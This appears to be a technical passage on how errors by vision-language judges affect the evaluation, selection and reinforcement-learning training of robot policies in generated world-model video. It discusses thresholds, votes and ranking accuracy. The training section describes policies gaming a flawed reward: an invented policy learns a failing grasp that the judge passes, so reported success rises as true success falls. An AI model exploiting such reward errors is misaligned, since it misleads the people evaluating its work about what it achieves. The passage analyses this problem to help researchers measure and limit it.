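This judge agreed with human-verified labels on 42 of 48 episodes, or 87.5% (95% confidence interval about 75% to 94%). Yang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.545 between the judge's confidence and the labels. If half the episodes had been successes, six wrong verdicts would normally give a correlation of about 0.75 between verdict and label. The reported correlation is lower, which suggests that most episodes had the same label. A judge that always gave that label would then have done fairly well too. The validation does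 not separate false positives from false negatives.

Yang and colleagues reserved the real frames for a separate question, whether objects stay intact. At each of 16 moments, InternVL3-78B compares the generated frame with the real one and checks that the target object is visible, that nothing has an unnatural shape and that nothing has appeared or vanished without a cause. This evaluator agreed with people on 24 of 26 episodes. The real frame helps by showing what the object should look like, but a difference in timing could make the object seem to be missing.

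The two results suggest using a reference for the appearance and final position of an object, but not for the movement of the arm. A researcher could crop the reference to the object and its target, or replace it with a written success criterion. Neither option is certain to reduce errors, so the researcher should test the judge with and without the reference on the same labelled clips.

Many generated rollouts have no reference video. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy on new instructions for existing scenes, such as putting yellow corn in a red cup, and these instructions had no demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues' edited scenes have no reference either. An error rate measured with a reference video does not apply to these rollouts.

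### Camera views and grades in RoboWorld

Jeon and colleagues tested how two choices affected the match between GPT-4o's ranking of eight robot policies and the RoboArena leaderboard.

In the usual prompt, GPT-4o judges progress from two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera only to look for simulator errors. For example, if the fixed cameras show the gripper beside a cup but the wrist camera shows no cup, under the scoring guide this counts as the simulation breaking down during the approach, and the rollout gets 1 out of 5. In the alternative prompt, all three views count equally towards success. The other change replaced the grades from 0 to 5 with a count of completed tasks.

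| Version of the judge | Rank correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Fixed views for success, grades from 0 to 5 | 0.970 |
| Completed tasks only | 0.922 |
| All views for success, grades from 0 to 5 | 0.862 |

These figures are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the policies and ignore the distances between their scores. Without ties, the correlation for eight policies is

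$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{8(8^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{84}$$

where *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The reported values correspond to totals of about 2.5, 6.5 and 11.5 for the squared differences. (A total can end in a half if two policies tie.) In an otherwise perfect ranking, swapping two neighbouring policies adds 2. The change to completed tasks therefore did about as much damage as two such swaps, and the change in camera views about as much as four or five.

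With only eight policies, a few changes in rank can alter the result considerably. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.84 to 0.99 for the usual version and 0.40 to 0.97 for the version with all views. Both versions ranked the same policies, so the overlap does not prove that they perform equally well. But the experiment is too small to show that the wrist view would do similar harm with other policies or another judge.

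The correlations also don't show which errors increased. If the target vanishes from the wrist view, a judge may mark an attempt as failed even though the fixed cameras show it succeeding. A close view of the gripper around a cup may hide the gap between the cup and the plate, so the judge marks a failed placement as successful. Human labels for each rollout would show which error is more common.

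The grades give partial credit for progress before the simulation breaks down, but the credit can be undeserved. A policy whose cup vanished from the gripper might have dropped it if the simulation had continued.

Under the scoring guide, GPT-4o can give the top grade of 5 only if it sees the robot handle the target and confirms from neighbouring frames that the goal state lasts. It receives only one frame per second, so these checks cannot rule out a brief jump between frames. Counting only rollouts graded 5 as successes sets a threshold, and lowering it to 4 would let in near misses and broken simulations.

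### Thresholds on probabilities and votes

Some judges produce a probability. A vision-language model that answers "yes" or "no" assigns a probability to each possible answer before choosing one. A program can turn these into a score:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The detector passes a rollout if its probability of "yes" is above a threshold. *VLAW* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.8, so it would reject a clip that scores 0.65. The same clip would pass at a threshold of 0.5.

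Raising the threshold can only change the judge's verdicts from success to failure, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same. The size of each change depends on how many clips score between the old and new thresholds. If the judge gives a failed clip a score of 0.97, the clip remains a false positive when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.8.

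Voting rules have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues collect five judgments of each rollout when they evaluate policies in the world model, and use the majority. Wang and colleagues require at least four of five judgments to be positive. The next table gives the chance that a rollout passes under each rule, assuming the five judgments are independent.

| Chance that one answer is "success" | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
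|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 53% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

Voting helps when the judge is usually right about a clip. If the judge labels a failed attempt a success 30% of the time, the majority rule reduces the attempt's chance of passing to 16%. If the video is misleading and the judge passes it 70% of the time, the same rule raises that chance to 84%. More votes make a verdict more repeatable, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

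A threshold can also apply to frames. Yang and colleagues classify objects as preserved if at least 70% of the 16 frame comparisons pass (12 or more), so a video could pass even if an object vanished in four of the sampled frames. The threshold makes the test less sensitive to a single mistaken answer, but the test can also miss a fault that could decide whether the task succeeded.

### Setting a threshold on held-out generated clips

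Chen's advice to choose the threshold on labelled examples from a new setting applies to generated video too, because artifacts can change the judge's scores. A researcher needs labelled rollouts from the same world model and tasks. None of them should have been used to train the judge or write its prompt. The procedure is:

1. Have several people label the depicted outcome of each clip, with "cannot be judged" as an option. Set those clips aside and count them separately.
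2. Divide the remaining clips into a tuning set and a test set. Put all clips with the same starting scene in the same set, so that near copies do not appear in both.
3. Fix the prompt, the frames, the camera views and the number of votes.
4. Decide which error rate is acceptable before looking at the scores.
5. Choose the threshold on the tuning set, then measure both error rates once on the test set.

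Here is an invented tuning set with 20 successes and 40 failures:

| Threshold | Successes passed | Failures passed | False negative rate | False positive rate | Success verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 10 | 10% | 25% | 18/28 = 64% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 5 | 20% | 12.5% | 16/21 = 76% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 2 | 30% | 5% | 14/16 = 88% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 55% | 0% | 9/9 = 100% |

For a false positive rate of at most 5%, the lowest suitable threshold in the table is 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes eight false positives but loses four correctly detected successes. Raising it further to 0.9 removes the last two false positives but loses another five successes.

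The judge could still pass some failures at a threshold of 0.9, despite the zero in the last row. With a true false positive rate of 7%, it would pass none of 40 independent failures about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent failures with no false positives.

The tuning set also makes the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is, because the researcher picked that threshold for its results on those clips. Suppose the test set has another 20 successes and 40 failures, and at a threshold of 0.8 the judge passes 13 of the successes and 4 of the failures. The false negative rate is 35% and the false positive rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval for the latter from about 4% to 23%. The researcher should report these figures. Trying other thresholds on the test set until one gives a 5% false positive rate would turn the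 test set into a second tuning set.

The share of success verdicts that are correct depends on how common successes are, as do GPT-5's error rates from RoboArena. It is 76% (13 of 17) on the test set, but would fall to 42% if only a tenth of new rollouts showed a success.

No threshold can separate hallucinated successes from real ones if the judge gives both the same high scores. If the verdicts have to predict executed outcomes, the researcher therefore also needs the test clips labeled with those outcomes.

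The researcher should also repeat the procedure after changing the prompt, the camera views or the world model.

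## What the errors do to evaluation, selection and training

The right balance between false positives and false negatives depends on how the verdict is used. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, compares the effects of a false positive in different uses. In an evaluation, a false positive inflates the reported score. If the detector can stop a running attempt, a false positive ends the attempt early. In training, optimisation can amplify the error.

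### How judge errors change a reported success rate

GPT-4o could rank the policies in *RoboWorld* well despite its generous scores because, with fixed error rates, reported success is a straight line in true success. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed when executed, FPR the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. The line is then

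$$\text{reported success} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

Since the label here is the executed outcome, both rates include the simulator's errors as well as the judge's.

The next table uses a TPR of 90% throughout:

| Policy | True success | FPR | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 41% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 62% |
| A, with more convincing failures | 30% | 50% | 62% |

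In the first two rows, the detector has the same error rates on both policies, so B still scores higher. In the third row, the detector has a higher FPR on A, and the policies tie even though B succeeds twice as often. This could happen if A usually fails by dropping the cup right beside the plate and B usually fails by not reaching the cup at all. If the FPR on A were above 50%, A would score higher than B.

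The difference can also inflate the better policy's reported lead. A well-trained policy often fails by a small margin, and a judge is more likely to pass those failures.

Even with equal error rates, the judge makes policies harder to tell apart. The true gap between A and B is 30 points, but the reported gap is 21. Measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision takes about twice as many rollouts.

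A researcher who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported success} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For policy A, this gives (41% − 20%) / 70% = 30%. However, the result is sensitive to the FPR. The estimate would be 35% with an assumed FPR of 15%, and 25% with an assumed FPR of 25%. The correction also needs separate error rates for each policy, because applying B's FPR of 20% to the third row would give A a success rate of 60%.

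### Rankings and success rates in two world models

In *Pelican-Sim 1.0*, the ranking of policies became accurate before the estimated success rates did. Before the world model had trained on any RoboTwin rollouts from the test tasks, the rank correlation for the five policy versions was 0.8, with two of the ten pairs in the wrong order. With 200 rollouts, the order was perfect, but the estimated success rates were still off by 4.0 points on average. All five versions came from one training run, so their failures probably looked alike, which makes ranking easier.

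*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two world models on eight policies whose success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The world models were the paper's own, also called PrimeSim, and Wan2.2-FT, a public video model fine-tuned on the same group of tasks. Each policy started from the same 300 initial states in LIBERO and in each world model.

In LIBERO, a program checked success from the exact positions of the objects. In the world models, Davies and colleagues used a reward classifier that they had fine-tuned on frames from those tasks. It assessed every generated frame separately, and an episode counted as a success if any frame passed.

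| World model | Rank correlation with LIBERO | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | 1.00 | 2.8 points |
| Wan2.2-FT | 0.90 | 8.3 points |

PrimeSim's average error is about as small as the test could measure. With 300 attempts each in LIBERO and the world model, chance alone would produce an average gap of about three points if the runs were independent. The runs share starting states, so the gap due to chance should be somewhat smaller.

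Wan2.2-FT's largest errors were on the best policies:

| Success in LIBERO | Underestimate | Success in Wan2.2-FT |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

The policy with the highest success rate in LIBERO has the lowest of the three in Wan2.2-FT. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but underestimates of 12 to 18 points are too large to be. Someone using this world model to choose the final version of a policy would learn almost nothing about which of the three was best.

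The formula helps to explain why an imperfect evaluation can be too harsh on strong policies without being harsh on weak ones. Reported and true success are equal when

$$p = \frac{\text{FPR}}{1 - \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the reported success rate equals the true rate when the true rate is 67%. The detector overestimates policies below that point, because false positives outnumber missed successes, and underestimates policies above it. For example, it would report 79.5% for a policy that succeeds 85% of the time. Wan2.2-FT's underestimates are larger than this 5.5-point gap, so its TPR was probably well below 90%.

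The comparison cannot show whether Wan2.2-FT failed to generate the completed task or generated it in a form that the classifier did not recognise. Because an episode passes if the classifier detects success in a single frame, missed successes are less likely, which is some evidence that the completed task was often absent from the video. Human labels for the generated episodes would settle the question.

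### Filtering candidates

Selection can mean keeping every candidate that passes, for example to build a training set. When successes are rare, many of the accepted candidates are failures even if the judge's error rates are low. If one candidate in ten would succeed, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% accepts as many failures as successes. The FPR would have to fall to about 1.1% for nine out of ten accepted candidates to be successes.

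The detector accepts the failures that it scores most like successes, not a random sample of all failures, so examples of the same mistake can make up a large part of the resulting set.

### Choosing the best of ten

A robot that can carry out only one action sequence needs the best candidate rather than every good one. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* tested this kind of selection on five RoboTwin tasks with 200 starting conditions each. A policy proposed ten action sequences, the world model generated a video for each, and the fine-tuned judge scored the videos. The score combined the probability of success with partial credit for progress, and the judge's rating of visual validity scaled the total down for incoherent videos. The program then ran the highest-scoring sequence in RoboTwin.

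| Method of choosing | Success in RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| Take the first candidate | 43.2% |
| Choose at random | 43.5% |
| Judge the starting image and planned motion, without generated video | 48.7% |
| Judge videos from Ctrl-World | 52.3% |
| Judge videos from Pelican-Sim | 63.8% |
| Oracle: run all ten in RoboTwin and take a success if there is one | 68.1% |

Oracle selection gained 24.9 points over taking the first candidate. Selection with Pelican-Sim achieved 20.6 of those points, or 83%, while selection with Ctrl-World achieved 37%. The same judge scored both, so the better video evidently made the scores more useful. But the judge had trained on video from world models, and if that included Pelican-Sim's output, it may have been better at judging Pelican-Sim's videos than Ctrl-World's.

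The team also varied the number of candidates. Selection recall is the share of starting conditions in which the chosen candidate succeeds, counting only those with at least one successful candidate.

| Candidates | At least one would succeed | The chosen one succeeds | Selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 51.2% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 58.0% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 94.1% |
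| 10 | 68.1% | 63.8% | 93.7% |

Recall was 100% with one candidate because there was nothing to choose between. With ten, the procedure missed an available success in 4.3% of all starting conditions. More candidates still raised the success rate, but the last two added only 1.3 points and increased the time per decision from 10.7 to 15.9 seconds.

The judge's recall of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds because choosing at random had a recall of 63.9%. Success depended heavily on the starting condition. If ten candidates each had an independent 43.2% chance, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 68.1%. In conditions where any candidate succeeded, almost two thirds of the candidates did on average, so the judge often had several right answers to choose from.

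Selection is much harder when successes are rare. Suppose exactly one candidate would succeed, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the program picks at random among the candidates that pass, or among all of them if none passes. The chance of picking the success falls from 90% with two candidates to 59% with ten and 18% with fifty, because each extra failure could be a false positive. The recall in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* fell more slowly partly because larger sets of candidates also contained more successes, and partly because graded scores can separate two candidates that would both pass a yes-or-no test.

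### Why training amplifies a judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that actions in highly rewarded rollouts become more likely. If the reward is the judge's verdict, training raises reported success. Under the formula for reported success, the policy can earn the same reward in two ways. It can succeed more often, which raises *p*, or it can fail in ways that are reported as success because of simulator and judge errors, which raises the FPR.

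Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which several of these projects use, compares rollouts from the same starting scene. For a rollout with reward *R*, the size and direction of the update depend on its advantage:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation in the group}}$$

If all eight rollouts in a group fail when executed, correct verdicts give them the same reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge passes one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the whole update comes from a false positive.

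In a group with four real successes and one false one, each of the five has an advantage of only +0.77. A false positive therefore has the most influence on tasks where the policy seldom succeeds, which are often the tasks researchers most want to use training for. The training procedure in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* replaces groups whose rewards hardly differ, but this does not help here because the false positive makes the rewards differ.

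Repeated training can turn a rare mistake into a common behaviour. Consider an invented policy that approaches a cup in three ways:

- A firm grasp, which succeeds when executed. The judge passes 80% of these videos.
- A grasp slightly beside the cup, which fails when executed. The simulator usually shows the cup rising anyway, and the judge passes 95% of the videos.
- A complete miss, which also fails. The judge passes 5% of the videos.

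In every round, the program keeps the rollouts that pass and trains the policy to copy them in the same proportions:

| Training rounds | Firm grasp (true success) | Grasp beside the cup | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 26.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 31.8% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 35.8% | 85.3% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 39.9% | 86.0% |

The first round of training helps a lot because it removes most of the complete misses. After the second round, reported success keeps rising while true success falls. A researcher relying only on the judge's verdicts would keep training, even though the policy from round two was the best.

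Training can also make a policy handle the wrong object. Luo and colleagues found that optimising a policy against a reward model added 10.9 percentage points of wrong-object failures, according to a table of judge errors in the survey by Li and colleagues. It is unclear from the table whether the frames were generated, so the figure should not count as a measurement on neural-simulator video. The same problem could easily arise there, particularly with a prompt as lenient about object identity as WorldGym's.

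### Evidence from training inside world models

Jiang and colleagues observed a gap of this kind while training policies in *WoVR*. Success in the world model, as judged by their reward classifier, could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. They attribute the gap to the updated policy's actions, which no longer matched the world model's training data.

Their remedy was to pause, collect 1,000 attempts with the updated policy and train the world model on them. Afterwards the two success rates agreed more closely. A comparison on two groups of LIBERO tasks shows that the source of the extra data mattered more than the amount:

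| Attempts used to train the world model | Policy's average success after training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the updated one | 82.5% |

Before any of this training, the policy's success rate was 50.0%. Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the updated policy added 6.7. This suggests that much of the gap came from the simulator. The classifier may also have contributed, since the updated policy's failures could have looked different from those the classifier had trained on. The success curves show how far the two rates diverged, but not how many rollouts were hallucinated successes.

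Jiang and colleagues also started some imagined rollouts shortly before the point where the policy tended to fail. The world model then had fewer frames to generate before reaching that point, and so fewer chances to drift. Without these later starting points, average success on the same two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Imperfect rewards can still improve a policy. Jiang and colleagues started with a policy that averaged 40.5% success across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, and gave each training method 2,500 attempts per group in LIBERO. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised the average to 44.6%, while using them to train a world model and then practising inside it raised the average to 69.5%. The generated rollouts contained errors, but the policy could practise on far more of them than of the LIBERO attempts. The quality of the world model still mattered.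 Zhu and colleagues' method, WMPO, averaged 50.9% but made no gain on LIBERO-Long, where rollouts have more time to drift.

Davies and colleagues found no growing gap in a shorter experiment. After 200 GRPO steps inside PrimeSim, the policy's success rate in LIBERO had risen from 61.7% to 73.2%. The estimate from PrimeSim and the classifier rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so it was within two points of the LIBERO rate both before and after training. This does not rule out a gap after more steps, because they deliberately kept the training short and the invented policy above also improved at first.

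### Separating simulator error from judge error in training

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* compares training on generated rollouts with training in RoboTwin. The policies in the next table all started from the same version. RoboTwin's own task checker measured their final success rates over five tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Success in RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 62.7% |
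| Imitate generated rollouts that the judge passed | 67.0% |
| GRPO on generated rollouts, reward only for final success | 68.5% |
| GRPO on generated rollouts, with progress and validity in the reward | 75.4% |
| GRPO in RoboTwin, reward from the task checker | 83.8% |

The best policy trained on generated rollouts improved by 12.7 points, 60% of the 21.1-point gain from training in RoboTwin. With a reward only for final success, the improvement was 27% of the RoboTwin gain.

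The remaining gap of 8.4 points mixes the judge's errors with the simulator's. In addition, the policy learned to react to generated images, which differ from those in RoboTwin even when the outcome is right. Two more training runs would help to separate them:

| Where the policy practises | Reward from the judge | Reward from RoboTwin's checker |
|---|---|---|
| In generated video | 75.4% | Not reported |
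| In RoboTwin | Not reported | 83.8% |

For the missing run in the top row, a program would execute each imagined action sequence in RoboTwin and use the result as the reward. The policy would still practise on generated images, but hallucinated successes would receive no reward. For the missing run in the bottom row, the judge would score RoboTwin videos, so the only remaining errors would be the judge's. All four runs should use the same form of reward, because adding progress and validity to it made a 6.9-point difference by itself.

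Part of that difference may come from how the progress reward treats brief mistakes. The judge scores the rollout at several points, and the reward adds up the changes in progress. Let *pⱼ* be the progress score at point *j* and *aⱼ* the validity score, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \gamma^{\,j-1} a_j\,(p_j - p_{j-1}) + \beta\, a_J\, q$$

where *q* is the judge's confidence in final success, *γ* reduces the weight of later changes and *β* sets the size of the bonus for success. If a flicker raises the progress score from 0.4 to 0.9 and the score then returns to 0.4, the reward first gains 0.5 and then loses nearly the same amount. The mistake almost cancels out, provided that validity stays about the same and *γ* is close to 1. A mistake at the end of the rollout does not cancel, because no later score corrects it. The experiment changed the progress and validity terms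 together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

### Stopping at the first success

Unlike a reward that cancels brief mistakes, some rules make one positive verdict final. In *PrimeSim*, the whole episode counts as a success if the classifier passes a single frame. Other systems could use the same rule to end a rollout as soon as the judge detects success and avoid generating the remaining frames.

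Small error rates add up over many checks, as they do with Zhu and colleagues' clip-by-clip classifier. If the judge checks a failing rollout 50 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring frames are alike, and false positives tend to cluster in a few rollouts. Suppose the false-positive rate per check is 0.1% in nine tenths of the failing rollouts and 9.1% in the other tenth, where an object has changed shape. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance of a false stop over 50 checks is now 14%. If the judge gave false positives in either every frame or no frames of each failing rollout, that chance would be 1%.

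The false positive rate can also change during a rollout. Later frames may contain more artifacts as drift accumulates, in which case a rate measured on the first few frames would be too low for the rest. It is safer to run the complete stopping rule on labelled failures and count how many rollouts it ends than to calculate that number from single frames.

Requiring several positive verdicts in a row would remove errors that last only one frame, but not errors caused by an object that stays in the wrong shape. Similarly, regenerating the video with new noise does not remove a false success that recurs.

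A false stop can do more harm in training than in evaluation. If the judge ends the rollout while the gripper is still holding a toy above the towel where it belongs, the simulator never generates the frames in which the robot might carry the toy away or drop it on the table. The mistake can't be corrected by a later verdict, and training gives the policy no incentive to release the toy.

Some methods weight their updates in a way that could make this worse. Jiang and colleagues count only the steps up to the first success and divide the rollout's contribution by that number. A false success after 20 steps therefore changes the policy five times as much per step as a real success after 100, if their advantages are equal. The weighting concentrates learning on short rollouts, which have had little time to drift. This is useful when the detector is right, but with false positives it favours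 whatever behaviour triggers them soonest.

Detectors that look for failure also do harm when they stop an attempt too readily. Li and colleagues cite a study of monitors that interrupt a robot policy and reset the attempt when they detect that it is failing. Even if a monitor caught every failure instantly, its unnecessary resets would outweigh its benefits once false alarms exceeded about 2–3% of cases. A real monitor with a false alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening. The study used LIBERO-Plus, an engine-based benchmark, so these limits do not transfer directly to generated frames, where a reset uses only computing time. A system's acceptable false alarm rate has to be worked out from the loss each interruption causes.
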